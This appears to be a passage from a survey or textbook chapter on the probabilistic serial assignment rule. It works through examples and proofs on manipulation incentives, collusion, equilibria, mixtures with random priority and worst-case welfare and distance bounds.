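Suppose agent 1 ranks the items a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them b, a, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. If everyone is truthful, agents 2 and 3 finish b at time 1/2 while agent 1 eats a alone. Agent 2 then joins agent 1 at a, which lasts until time 3/4. If agent 1 reports b, a, c instead, all three agents start with b and finish it at time 1/3. Agents 1 and 2 then share a until time 5/6. Agent 1's chances are:

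| Agent 1's report | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (true) | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| b, a, c (false) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The lie lowers agent 1's chance of getting a but raises its chance of avoiding c from 3/4 to 5/6. If agent 1's utilities for a, b and c are 1, v and 0, its expected utility is 3/4 from telling the truth and 1/2 + v/3 from lying. Agent 1 therefore gains by lying when v is greater than 3/4.

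Agent 1 gains by eating b, the contested item, first. Both other agents start with b, so it will be gone by the time a truthful agent 1 has finished a. Nobody else starts with a, so plenty of a will be left if agent 1 comes to it late.

The lie helps only if agent 1 is right about the other agents' rankings. If agents 2 and 3 also ranked the items a, b, c, the same lie would give agent 1 no chance of a, a 2/3 chance of b and a 1/3 chance of c. Reporting truthfully would give agent 1 a 1/3 chance of each item, which is better whatever its utilities. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2015), in *Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, note that truthful reporting is the cautious choice for an agent who knows nothing about the other rankings.

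### What a lie cannot do

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that PS is weakly strategyproof when each agent gets one item, meaning that no lie produces a lottery that strictly dominates the truthful one. This holds because an agent who postpones a favourite item always loses something.

Suppose a truthful agent's favourite item, a, runs out at time T, so the agent gets it with probability T. If T is 1, the agent is certain to get a and has nothing to gain by lying. Otherwise, suppose the agent first spends a time d less than T eating other items. Those items run out no later than before, so the other agents turn to a no later than before. By time T, they have eaten at least as much of a as they did originally, and at most d of it is left. The agent shares this remainder with at least one other agent, and so loses at least d/2 of a by the delay. Waiting until time T or later does not help either.

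A lie that leaves the chance of the favourite unchanged must therefore start with the favourite. The same argument then applies to the second-best item, and so on down the ranking. The lie lowers the agent's chance of the first item it affects, so the new lottery cannot dominate the truthful one. It also follows that an agent who values each item far more than the next never gains by lying. An agent can gain only when close to indifferent between some of the items, as agent 1 is when v exceeds 3/4.

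Balbuzanov, in *Convex Strategyproofness with an Application to the Probabilistic Serial Mechanism*, points out that weak strategyproofness alone guarantees rather little. Imagine a rule under which an agent can choose between three lotteries over a, b and c:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| One lie | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Another lie | 0.41 | 0 | 0.59 |

Neither lie dominates the truth, because one gives a lower chance of a and the other a higher chance of c. But an agent who tosses a coin to choose between the lies has chances of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, which dominate the truth. So for any utilities that fit the ranking, at least one of the lies is better than the truth.

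Balbuzanov calls a rule *convexly strategyproof* if no such random mixture of lies dominates the truth. He proves that this is equivalent to the following condition: whatever the others report, reporting truthfully is best for at least one utility function that fits the agent's ranking. PS meets this stronger condition, since reporting truthfully is best for an agent who values each item far more than the next.

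These guarantees do not extend to all versions of PS. Balbuzanov notes that the extension to rankings with ties is not even weakly strategyproof. Kojima showed in 2009 that weak strategyproofness also fails when agents receive several items. Suppose agent A ranks four items w, x, y, z and agent B ranks them x, y, z, w. If both are truthful, A eats w while B eats x, and they then share y and z. If A puts x first, the two share x until time 1/2. Because B ranks w last, A can then eat all of w while B eats all of y, and they share z. A still gets w for certain and now has a half chance of x instead of a half chance of y.

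### Why other fair rules have the same problem

Nesterov (2014), in *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment*, proved that no rule for three or more agents is ex post efficient, sd-envy-free and strategyproof all at once. A strategyproof rule would remove agent 1's reason to lie, but it would have to give up one of the other two properties. For three agents, the proof uses the example above with different labels.

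Under the true rankings, ex post efficiency rules out giving b to agent 1, because whoever got a would rather have b and would swap. It also rules out giving a to agent 3, who would swap it for c. Agents 2 and 3 both like b best, so each must have a 1/2 chance of it, or one would envy the other. Agent 3 therefore has a 1/2 chance of c. Agents 1 and 2 both like c least, so they must divide the remaining 1/2 chance of c equally, with 1/4 each, which gives the PS table.

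After agent 1's lie, all three reports put b first, so each agent must have a 1/3 chance of it. Agent 3 still cannot get any of a, so it gets c with probability 2/3. Agents 1 and 2 each have a 1/6 chance of c, again as under PS. Any rule that is ex post efficient and sd-envy-free must therefore reward the same lie.

RP avoids the problem by allowing agent 2 to envy agent 1. If agent 1 is truthful under RP, their chances of a, b and c are 5/6, 0 and 1/6. The lie would give agent 1 the same lottery as under PS, but this is now worse than the lottery they get by being truthful.

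### Bogomolnaia and Moulin's impossibility theorem

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that, with four or more agents, no rule that treats equals equally is both ordinally efficient and strategyproof. This holds even if the organiser accepts some envy, as RP does.

The conflict between these properties shows up when an agent swaps two neighbouring items in their report. A strategyproof rule must leave the agent's chances of all other items unchanged. The old and new rankings have the same k best items for every k except the one that separates the swapped pair. If the agent's chance of getting one of those k items changed, somebody with one of the two rankings would gain by reporting the other.

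This condition lets us work out many tables of probabilities from a few easy cases. If three agents all rank the items a, b, c, equal treatment gives each a 1/3 chance of every item. Now suppose agent 3 swaps a and b. Agent 3's chance of c must stay at 1/3, and efficiency requires the chance of b to be 2/3. Agents 1 and 2 have the same ranking, so they split the rest equally, and each gets a, b and c with chances 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3.

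With three agents and three items, steps like this eventually determine the table for every set of rankings. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that, in this case, RP is the only rule that is ex post efficient and strategyproof and treats equals equally. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) prove the same result for four agents and four items with a much longer case analysis in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*. Earlier researchers had checked the four-agent result by computer.

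The impossibility for four agents follows from this. Every ordinally efficient rule is also ex post efficient, so a rule with the three properties in Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem would have to be RP. But RP is not ordinally efficient in the earlier four-agent example of waste. For larger groups, we can suppose that each additional agent has a different favourite item, and that the first four agents like these items less than a, b, c and d. An efficient rule must then give each additional agent their favourite for certain, and the same conflict arises among the first four.

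An organiser can have any two of ordinal efficiency, strategyproofness and fairness. Letting agents choose in a fixed order is ordinally efficient and strategyproof, but it favours whoever goes first. Giving everyone an equal chance of every item is strategyproof and fair but wasteful. PS is fair and ordinally efficient but not strategyproof.

Nesterov found that the impossibility remains when equal treatment of equals is replaced with other modest fairness requirements. With four or more agents, no ordinally efficient and strategyproof rule is weakly sd-envy-free, and none guarantees every agent a lottery at least as good, by stochastic dominance, as an equal chance of every item. So if an organiser gives everyone equal shares and lets them trade to an efficient table, with no trade leaving anyone worse off, agents will sometimes have a reason to lie.

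### The alternatives to RP

For a long time, nobody knew whether RP was the only rule for larger groups that is ex post efficient and strategyproof and treats equals equally. Basteck and Ehlers recently found others for any problem with at least five agents and five items. Ben Zaquen and Holzman settled the remaining cases. If every agent prefers any item to none, RP is the only such rule when there are at most three agents, or four agents and four items. In all other cases, there are alternatives. Even with several further conditions, including bounded invariance, RP is not the only such rule in large enough groups.

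Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem also applies to the alternatives, so they too must be wasteful for some rankings when there are as many items as agents. *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* studies how small the waste can be when agents may prefer nothing to some items. Suppose agent 1 will accept a or c and prefers a, agent 2 will accept b or c and prefers b, and agents 3 and 4 will accept a or b and prefer b. Under RP, nobody takes c if agents 1 and 2 are the first two to choose, which happens with probability 1/6. But agent 1 also has a 1/6 chance of getting nothing, even though they would accept c. PS allocates all of c in this example.

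*Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* measures waste by the probability that could move in this way from "unassigned" to an agent who wants the item. If the problem is large enough to include an example like this one, any strategyproof and ex post efficient rule that treats equals equally must waste at least 1/6 for some rankings. RP never wastes more than 1/6 when there are four agents or three items. A second measure is the total amount of an unassigned item that could go to all the agents who want it and might otherwise get nothing. By that measure, such a rule must waste at least 1/4 for some rankings, and RP achieves this bound with three items. In these small problems, therefore, no rule with all three properties has a better worst case than RP.

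### How much one agent can gain

Even an agent's best lie may gain it little. In the three-agent example, agent 1 gains most when b is almost as good as a, and lying then raises its expected utility from 3/4 to about 5/6, or by about 11%. Wang, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, proved that when there are no more items than agents and no item is worth less than zero, a lie can multiply an agent's expected utility by at most 3/2.

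Their proof starts by showing that the worst case arises when the agent values some items at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. A truthful agent then eats only wanted items until the last of them runs out, at time T, so the agent's utility is about T. A liar also cannot eat wanted items after they have all run out. They last longest if the liar eats none of them, so the liar's utility is at most the time for which they would last if the agent were not there at all. For most values of T, the question is therefore how much longer the other agents would take to finish these items alone. There are three cases:

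- If T is less than 1/2, every wanted item the agent eats runs out before time 1/2. Two agents cannot finish an item that quickly, so at least two others must be eating it at the end. If the agent were absent, those two could eat the agent's share in half the time the agent took. The items would last at most until 3T/2.
- If T is at least 2/3, the bound is immediate because nobody can have a utility above 1.
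- If T is between 1/2 and 2/3, there may be one item that the agent shares with only one other agent at the end. Wang and colleagues need a much more detailed argument here, which tracks how the delay at this item affects the others.

The bound is the best possible. For example, suppose there are ten agents and ten items. Agents 1 and 2 rank the items from 1 to 10, and the other eight rank them from 2 to 10 and put item 1 last. Agent 1 wants only items 1 to 4, all about equally. If agent 1 is truthful, agents 1 and 2 share item 1 until time 1/2. Items 2 to 4 are already gone by then, so agent 1's utility is 1/2.

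Agent 1 can instead start with items 2, 3 and 4. Nine agents finish these three items at time 1/3, and agent 1 gets 1/3 of an item in total. Item 1 is still 2/3 uneaten because only agent 2 has been eating it. Agent 1 gets half of what remains, or another 1/3, and ends up with 2/3 instead of 1/2, which is larger by a factor of 4/3. If the example has n agents, with n even, and agent 1 wants the first n/2 − 1 items, the factor is 3(n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which approaches 3/2 as n grows.

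Gains this large require unusual rankings and a liar who knows all of them. Wang and colleagues also generated random rankings for groups of 8 to 20 agents and tried every order in which the liar could report the items it wanted. The best lie raised utility by only 2% to 6% on average, even though they chose the type of utilities that makes lying most profitable. In large markets with many copies of each item, the incentive to lie can disappear.

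If there are more items than agents, the maximum factor rises to 2. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to *Bounded incentives in manipulating the probabilistic serial rule* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In the example with w, x, y and z, agent A could multiply its utility by 3/2 if w and x were equally valuable and the other items were worthless. With more agents, A can almost double its utility by taking a small share of many contested items and then returning to a favourite that nobody else has touched.

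### Collusion

Agents can gain more by lying together. Huang, Tao and colleagues proved that if c agents collude under PS, none of them can multiply their utility by more than c + 1, but all of them can come arbitrarily close to this factor at once. So two colluders can nearly triple their utilities. The result covers cases with more items than agents and assumes additive values.

Their example has two colluders, agents 1 and 2, a large number of outsiders, and a long series of batches of items. Each batch contains one item for each agent, and a truthful agent eats its own item first. Agent 1 wants everything in the first 100 batches, and agent 2 wants everything in the first 10,000. The outsiders have no use for the colluders' items in these batches and rank them last. If everyone is truthful, agent 1 gets 100 items it wants and agent 2 gets 10,000.

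The colluders can instead begin with the outsiders' items in the first 10,000 batches. Because there are so many outsiders, each colluder still gets nearly one item per batch. The outsiders then move on to later batches, and the colluders return to their own items, which nobody has touched. Agent 1 takes both colluders' items from the first 100 batches, and agent 2 takes both from the other 9,900. Agent 1 ends up with nearly 300 wanted items. Agent 2 ends up with nearly 29,800, so the 200 items it gives up to agent 1 are a small loss by comparison.

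To prove the upper bound, Huang and colleagues cut each item into many equal pieces and let the agents take turns picking one piece at a time. If the pieces are small enough, this gives exactly the same shares as PS. In each round, a colluder picks one piece, and each of the c colluders can leave at most one extra piece for that colluder to take later. Each round therefore adds at most c + 1 pieces to that colluder's total, compared with one if everyone is truthful.

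Choosing the shares that maximise the product of the agents' utilities gives more protection against this kind of collusion. Under that rule, one member of a colluding group may still multiply their utility by almost c + 1, but no group can more than double the utility of every member. The rule requires the organiser to ask for utilities instead of rankings.

### Finding the best lie

Even an agent who knows everyone else's ranking may find it hard to work out which lie is best. Aziz and colleagues proved in their paper on manipulation that this problem is NP-hard. What the agent eats first affects when all the other agents move on to another item, which affects every later choice.

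This gives little protection in small problems, because a liar can try every ranking. Three items have only 6 rankings, and a computer can quickly check all 40,320 rankings of eight. Aziz and colleagues also found fast methods for finding the best lie in two special cases. In the first, the agent would accept any loss on less important items for the smallest improvement on a more important one. In the second, there are only two agents, and PS gives the same shares as cutting every item in half and letting the agents take turns picking halves. With two agents, the best lie is the same for all utilities that fit the agent's ranking.

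### When everyone acts strategically

If several agents are willing to lie, each has to take the others' lies into account. A set of reports is a pure Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only their own report. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2015), in *Equilibria Under the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, proved that PS always has at least one such equilibrium. They model the eating as a game in which agents take tiny turns one after another, then work backwards from the last turn to find each agent's best move.

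Agents may not reach an equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting their reports. Aziz and colleagues give an example with two agents and five items in which each agent keeps switching to the report that is best for it given the other's, and the reports cycle. They also prove that computing an equilibrium is NP-hard in general and that checking whether given reports form one is coNP-complete, so both tasks are probably infeasible in large problems.

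The agents' lies can destroy the properties for which an organiser would choose PS. In the original three-agent example, suppose v exceeds 3/4 and agent 1 reports b, a, c. Agents 2 and 3 still do best by telling the truth, whatever their utilities, so this is an equilibrium. The chances are now:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Agent 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

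Only one lottery produces this table, and with probability 1/3 it gives b to agent 1 and a to agent 2, who would both rather swap. The outcome is therefore not even ex post efficient, a standard that RP always meets. The lie also hurts agent 3, whose chance of b falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

Ekici and Kesten (2016), in *An equilibrium analysis of the probabilistic serial mechanism*, show that misreporting can also make the assignment unfair. In some problems, truthful reporting is not an equilibrium, and every equilibrium leads to an assignment that is neither ordinally efficient nor weakly sd-envy-free. Only agents who lied can be envious, because a truthful agent never has reason to envy anyone under PS. Ekici and Kesten recommend caution about using PS in small problems.

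Such losses may not be typical. For two agents, Aziz and colleagues found a fast way to compute an equilibrium that gives the same assignment as truthful reporting. In their experiments with real and artificial preferences, total utility in the vast majority of equilibria was at least as high as when everyone told the truth.

### Mixing PS and RP

An organiser who finds neither rule satisfactory can collect the rankings, then use PS with probability β and RP otherwise. Mennle and Seuken (2013) studied compromises of this kind in *Hybrid Mechanisms*.

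In the three-agent example, agent 1's lie leads to the same lottery under PS and RP, but the expected utility from reporting truthfully is 3/4 under PS and 5/6 under RP. Under the mixture, the lie benefits agent 1 only if v is greater than 1 − β/4. With an even mixture, agent 1 must therefore value b at more than 7/8 as much as a to gain from lying, while the threshold under PS alone is 3/4.

Mennle and Seuken measure truthfulness similarly, calling a rule *r-partially strategyproof* if lying never benefits agents who value each item at no more than r times any item they like better, counting the worst item as zero. Full strategyproofness corresponds to r = 1. For any r below 1 and any problem size, some mixture with a positive share of PS meets this standard. Increasing the share of PS can lower the highest r that the mixture satisfies, but never raise it. The organiser can therefore choose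 r and then compute the largest share of PS that satisfies it.

When all agents prefer PS to RP, a mixture with weight β on PS gives each of them a fraction β of the gain from moving fully to PS. In the four-agent example of waste, an even mixture gives everyone an 11/24 chance of their first choice, halfway between 5/12 under RP and 1/2 under PS. Mixing can make the waste small, but any share of RP, however small, keeps all of RP's positive chances in the table, so the mixture still fails the cycle test for ordinal efficiency.

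The compromise works because any swap of two neighbouring items in a report that changes an agent's lottery under PS also changes it under RP. The loss from lying under RP can then outweigh the gain under PS. Mennle and Seuken show that this fails if the organiser mixes RP with the Boston mechanism, which fills as many first choices as possible before considering second choices. Some lies help an agent under the Boston mechanism and make no difference under RP, so they still help in the mixture, however small the Boston mechanism's share is.

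## Worst-case bounds on lost welfare

PS uses only rankings, so it can miss improvements that would benefit everyone, as in the earlier example of three agents who all rank the items a, b, c. To find out how much welfare PS can lose this way, researchers assign the agents utilities that fit their rankings but are hidden from PS. They compare the welfare under PS with the best that an organiser who knew the utilities could achieve, and look for the case with the worst ratio. We assume throughout that agents report their true rankings.

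How much welfare PS can lose depends heavily on how we measure welfare. With n agents, PS can fall short of the highest total utility by a factor of order √n. But no other assignment can make every agent better off by a factor of more than ln n + 1. If the aim is to minimize the total distance between agents and their items, the loss can grow exponentially.

### Total utility

Adding up different people's utilities requires a common scale, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities do not have. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by a million does not change which lotteries that person prefers, but it makes everyone else almost irrelevant to the total. Suppose 100 agents have the same ranking, and one of them has an enormous utility for the top item and none for the rest. Total utility is highest when that agent gets the top item for certain. PS gives them only a 1/100 chance of it, so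 the total is lower by a factor of nearly 100.

Researchers therefore normalise the utilities. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, describe the two usual conventions. Under *unit-sum*, each agent's utilities add up to 1, and we assume none is negative. Under *unit-range*, each agent's best item is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0.

Even with normalised utilities, PS can lose a lot when a few specialists compete with many generalists, as Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2015) show in *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms*. Suppose there are 100 agents and ten popular items. Each of ten specialists values a different popular item at 1 and everything else at 0. Each of the other 90 agents, the generalists, values every popular item at 1/10 and the rest at 0. Tiny differences in utility can break the ties. If nine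 generalists start on each popular item, ten agents are eating each one and it runs out at time 1/10:

| | Number of agents | Utility of each under PS | Utility of each when the total is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 10 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Generalists | 90 | 1/100 | 0 |
| Total utility | | 1.9 | 10 |

PS achieves less than a fifth of the highest total. This hardly depends on how the generalists rank the popular items, because PS guarantees each generalist at least a 1/10 chance of getting one. Together, the 90 generalists therefore get at least nine of the ten popular items on average. With n agents, of whom √n are specialists, the loss is a factor of at least √n/2.

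The loss cannot be of a higher order than this, and the proof is short when agents are truthful. The agents together eat n items per unit of time, so the jth item to run out lasts until at least time j/n. Until then, the agent who would get it in the best assignment eats either that item or something they like better, so PS gives them at least a fraction j/n of the item's value to them.

This guarantee is weakest when all the value in the best assignment comes from items that run out early. Even then, PS achieves a total of at least W²/(2n), where W is the highest possible total, because no item can contribute more than 1. PS also achieves at least 1, because each agent does at least as well as with an equal chance of every item, which is worth at least 1/n. The ratio of W to PS's total is therefore at most W and at most 2n/W, so it never exceeds √(2n), or about 14 for 100 agents. Christodoulou,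 Filos-Ratsikas and their co-authors also proved that the bound stays of order √n if agents lie and reach an equilibrium.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that RP's worst-case loss is also of order √n, and that every rule based on rankings can lose this much. To see why, suppose 100 agents all rank the items from 1 to 100. Agent 1 values only item 1, agent 2 values items 1 and 2 almost equally, and so on up to agent 10, who values the first ten items. The other 90 agents value only item 1. If each of the first ten agents gets the item with their own number, the total is nearly 10. But all the rankings are the same, so any rule that treats equals equally gives everyone a 1/100 chance of each item, for a total of about 1.45. A rule that favours some agents can do as badly, since the favoured agents may be the ones who value only item 1.

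Such large losses require extreme utilities. Bhalgat, Chakrabarty and Khanna (2011), in *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money*, assume instead that each agent's utility falls linearly down their ranking. PS then guarantees roughly two thirds of the highest possible total utility. For RP, they show only that the guaranteed fraction is between 0.526 and 2/3.

### Gains for everyone

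In the example with specialists, the assignment with the highest total utility leaves the generalists with nothing, so they have no reason to want it. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Approximate Efficiency in Matching Markets*, proposed a measure that ignores gains made at other agents' expense. A lottery is γ-approximately efficient if no other lottery raises every agent's expected utility by a factor of γ. Each agent's utility is compared only with their own, so agents don't need a common utility scale, but every item must be worth at least zero to them.

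Immorlica and colleagues found cases in which PS loses a factor of order ln n by this measure. We can build a simple case of this kind with 16 agents who all rank the items from 1 to 16. They form four groups of four, and each agent values the items they want equally and has no use for the rest:

| Group | Items wanted | Chance of a wanted item under PS | Chance under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
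| First | 1 | 1/16 | 1/4, from item 1 |
| Second | 1 and 2 | 1/8 | 1/4, from item 2 |
| Third | 1 to 4 | 1/4 | 1/2, from items 3 and 4 |
| Fourth | 1 to 8 | 1/2 | 1, from items 5 to 8 |

The alternative at least doubles everyone's utility. Under PS, agents who would be just as happy with item 8 take shares of item 1, the only item the first group can use. We can extend the example with groups that each want twice as many items as the one before. Eight groups of 64 agents can all gain at least fourfold, and 16 groups of 16,384 can all gain at least eightfold. RP has the same losses here because it also gives everyone an equal chance of every item.

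Garg and colleagues proved that the loss under PS never exceeds ln n + 1. They start from the same fact as before, that the jth item to run out lasts until at least time j/n. A truthful agent therefore gets at least j/n times the value of that item, so the item is worth at most n/j times the agent's utility under PS. Now take any other assignment. An agent's gain, meaning their new utility divided by their utility under PS, satisfies

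gain ≤ sum over all items j of (n/j) × (the agent's new chance of item j)

Across all agents, the chances of receiving a given item add up to at most 1, so the agents' total gain is at most nH_n, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The average gain is therefore at most H_n, which is never more than ln n + 1.

The geometric mean of the gains is at most their average, so it is also at most H_n. Therefore, no assignment can have a geometric mean of utilities more than H_n times that of PS. It also follows that no assignment can multiply every agent's utility by more than H_n, since that would multiply the geometric mean by more than H_n too.

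For 10 agents, H_n is about 2.93 and ln n + 1 is about 3.30. For 1,000 agents, they are about 7.49 and 7.91. So even with 1,000 agents, no other assignment can make everyone eight times better off. The bound of ln n + 1 also holds for the version of PS with submodular limits on sets of items, as long as the limits let the agents eat at least one whole unit of any single item.

### What it takes to do better

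An organiser who knows the agents' utilities could in principle avoid this loss. The Hylland–Zeckhauser market is envy-free in expectation and ex ante Pareto efficient, but computing its outcome is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, although finding one may take an impractical amount of time. In the standard example, we start at one end of a path in an enormous network and have to find another end, of that path or any other. Another end must exist, but the path may be too long to follow. A fast method for solving any PPAD-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, including finding Nash equilibria. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that there is one.

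Replacing the market with some other procedure does not avoid the difficulty. As Garg and colleagues report, Tröbst and Vazirani proved in 2024 that finding any assignment that is both envy-free in expectation and ex ante Pareto efficient is PPAD-hard. An organiser who wants a fast method therefore has to relax one of the two properties:

| Method | What agents report | Envy before the draw | Largest gain possible for everyone | Computation |
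|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS | Rankings | None | ln n + 1 | Fast |
| Highest geometric mean without envy | Utilities | None | About 1.44 | Fast |
| Highest geometric mean | Utilities | At most a factor of 2 | None | Fast |
| Hylland–Zeckhauser market | Utilities | None | None | PPAD-hard |

The second method, due to Garg, Tao and Végh, finds the envy-free assignment with the highest geometric mean of utilities. This is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. The exact factor is e^(1/e), which comes from a comparison with the market, but the organiser never has to compute the market's prices.

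In a market where every agent has a budget of 1, an agent's lottery under any other assignment would cost some amount b at the market prices. If b is more than 1, the agent could have afforded a fraction 1/b of that lottery, so it is worth at most b times as much to them as the one they chose. If b is 1 or less, they could have bought it, so they gain nothing. All the new lotteries together cost at most n, so if a fraction α of the agents get lotteries that cost more than 1, these cost at most 1/α on average. The geometric mean of the factors by which agents' utilities change is then at most (1/α)^α. This is highest when α = 1/e, where it equals e^(1/e), or about 1.44.

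The market outcome is thus within a factor of 1.44 of the highest geometric mean. Because it is envy-free, the best envy-free assignment must be at least as good.

For large groups, 1.44 is a much better guarantee than ln n + 1. But the organiser has to ask participants for their utilities, and the guarantee applies only if they answer truthfully.

### Chores

PS has a much weaker guarantee when the items are chores. Garg and colleagues proved that no other assignment can reduce every agent's expected burden by more than a factor of n, and that a reduction by a factor of n/4 is sometimes possible.

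Suppose 100 agents rank 100 chores identically, from least to most unpleasant. For half of them, only the last chore carries a burden of about 1. For the other half, each of the last 51 chores does. All other burdens are positive but tiny. PS gives everyone a 1/100 chance of each chore, so the expected burden is about 0.01 for each agent in the first half and 0.51 for each agent in the second. The organiser could instead assign chores 50 to 99 at random among the first half, who hardly mind them, and the rest at random among the second half. Expected burdens would then be close to zero in the first half and about 0.02 in the second, where they would be about 25 times lower than under PS.

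To prove the upper bound, take any other assignment and list each agent's chores under it from least to most unpleasant. End each list at the first chore for which the agent has less than a 1/n chance of getting anything worse. The agent then has at least a 1/n chance of a chore at least as bad as the last one on the shortened list, so their burden is at least 1/n of that chore's. The shortened lists together account for more than n − 1 units of chores, so every one of the n chores, including the last to run out under PS, is on some agent's list. An agent with that last chore on their list could have eaten it at any time under PS, so they never ate anything worse. Their burden under PS is therefore less than n times their burden under the alternative.

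The bound requires every chore to be at least slightly unpleasant. Suppose there are two agents and two chores, and the only burden is agent 1's dislike of the second chore. If both agents start with the first chore, agent 1 has a half chance of getting the second. The organiser could have avoided any burden by giving the second chore to agent 2, so the ratio is infinite.

### Distances

The loss can be greater still when agents want items close to them, as when families want nearby schools. In *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching*, Charikar, Haqi and colleagues (2026) give agents and items hidden locations and assume that each agent ranks closer items higher. The distances can be any that fit the rankings, provided a direct route is never longer than a detour. A rule's *metric distortion* is the largest possible ratio of its expected total distance to the shortest total distance.

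Four agents stand on a road at positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. There are items at 2, 4 and 8, and a fourth just to the left of 0. The total distance is smallest, about 1, when the agent at 1 takes the item near 0 and the others take the items where they stand.

But the agent at 1 is very slightly closer to the item at 2, so they eat that first. It runs out at time 1/2, and the agent at 2 moves to the item at 4, which is very slightly closer than the one near 0. The item at 4 then runs out early as well, and the agent there moves to the item at 8. The final chances are:

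| | Item at 2 | Item at 4 | Item at 8 | Item near 0 | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Agent at 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Agent at 4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Agent at 8 | 0 | 0 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 1 |

The total is 4 instead of 1. With each step to the right, the chance of having to travel halves but the distance doubles, so every agent has the same expected distance. A longer road with n agents therefore gives a ratio of n.

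#### From linear to exponential growth

Charikar and colleagues found a worse case with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Each step except the two ends now has two separate locations, with an agent and an item at each. The agents who lose their items still move to the next step, but they arrive at different times.

Suppose the first item at some step runs out when a time d remains. The second item at that step has d left and three agents eating it, so it runs out when 2d/3 remains. The first item at the next step has had its own agent eating it from the start, a second agent since time d remained, and a third since 2d/3 remained. If it runs out when a time x remains, then

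(1 − x) + (d − x) + (2d/3 − x) = 1

so x = 5d/9. The remaining time shrinks by a factor of 5/9 at each step instead of 1/2. Since the distance still doubles, the last agent's expected distance grows by a factor of 10/9 per step. Each step uses two agents, so the growth is √(10/9), or about 1.054, per agent.

In small groups this makes little difference. With 20 agents, the total distance is about 25 times the shortest possible, compared with 20 times on the simple road. With 100 agents the ratio is about 2,500, and with 200 it is about 490,000. A matching upper bound on the worst case is a constant times 1.054ⁿ. The constant is so large that the simpler bound of 2ⁿ − 1, from the same paper, is lower for groups of up to a thousand.

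The worst-case ratio for RP is at least of order n/√(log n) and at most of order n. If the four agents on the road chose in order from left to right, the full cascade would occur and the total distance would be 15, but a random order usually interrupts the cascade.

#### Stopping before the end

Nearly all of the excess distance under PS can come from the last moments of eating. Charikar, Haqi and their co-authors proved that the distance built up by time t is at most t/(1 − t) times the shortest total. This bound equals the shortest total at time 1/2 and nine times that at time 0.9, and it grows without limit as t approaches 1.

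To derive the bound, let B be the total distance in the best (shortest) assignment and C the distance built up so far. At time t, each agent still has 1 − t left to eat, and we could supply it by sending every agent towards their item in the best assignment. If someone else has eaten part of that item, the route continues to them, then to their item in the best assignment, and so on until it reaches uneaten food. These routes use only links in the best assignment and links between agents and food they have already eaten, so their total length is at most B + C. Since agents always eat the closest remaining item, C grows at a rate of at most (B + C)/(1 − t), which limits C to B × t/(1 − t).

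The organiser can therefore stop the eating at time 1 − 1/(2n). The organiser can then always complete the table without more than doubling any entry, so the total distance is at most 4n − 2 times the shortest. Stopping much earlier would not work, because if all the agents have the same ranking, they do not start eating the last item until time 1 − 1/n and have eaten only half of it by time 1 − 1/(2n).

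On the road with four agents, eating stops at time 7/8, and there is only one way to complete the table:

| | Item at 2 | Item at 4 | Item at 8 | Item near 0 | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Agent at 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Agent at 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent at 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total falls from 4 to 1.5. The result is still ordinally efficient, since nobody gains a chance of getting an item that they had no chance of getting under PS. But it is no longer envy-free, because the agents at 1 and 2 both like the item at 2 best, and the agent at 1 now has a much lower chance of getting it.

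Truncated PS still has a worst case of nearly order n. Charikar and his co-authors improve on this by first dividing the agents and items into clusters whose members are close together. They stop PS or RP early, then use the clusters to find nearby items for agents who still need them, reassigning other agents within their own clusters where necessary. The resulting ratio is of order n^0.79, which is the first guarantee for any rule to grow more slowly than n. No rule based on rankings can do better than order log n.

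### Why the measures disagree

The three measures treat losses differently. Total utility can rise when a few agents gain a lot at the expense of many others, as in the example with specialists. Approximate Pareto efficiency does not count such a change as an improvement, so PS looks better by that measure. Distances and chores are costs, and a small chance of a very high cost can outweigh everything else. PS is vulnerable to this because its fairness guarantees concern an agent's chance of getting one of its best items, while the high costs come from the items left at the end.

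The relative loss also depends on where zero is set. Suppose each agent on the road values an item at 10 minus its distance. The highest total utility is then about 39, and PS achieves 36, which is only 8% less. The same assignment has a total distance four times the shortest. Zero distance means a perfect match, so when the shortest total is close to zero, even a small absolute loss can be several times as large.

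Total utility is the right measure if benefits have a real common unit, such as money saved or hours of work. Without one, the result depends on how utilities are normalised, and approximate Pareto efficiency is more suitable. It is also closer to a complaint that participants in a housing draw might reasonably make, that another lottery would have been much better for all of them.

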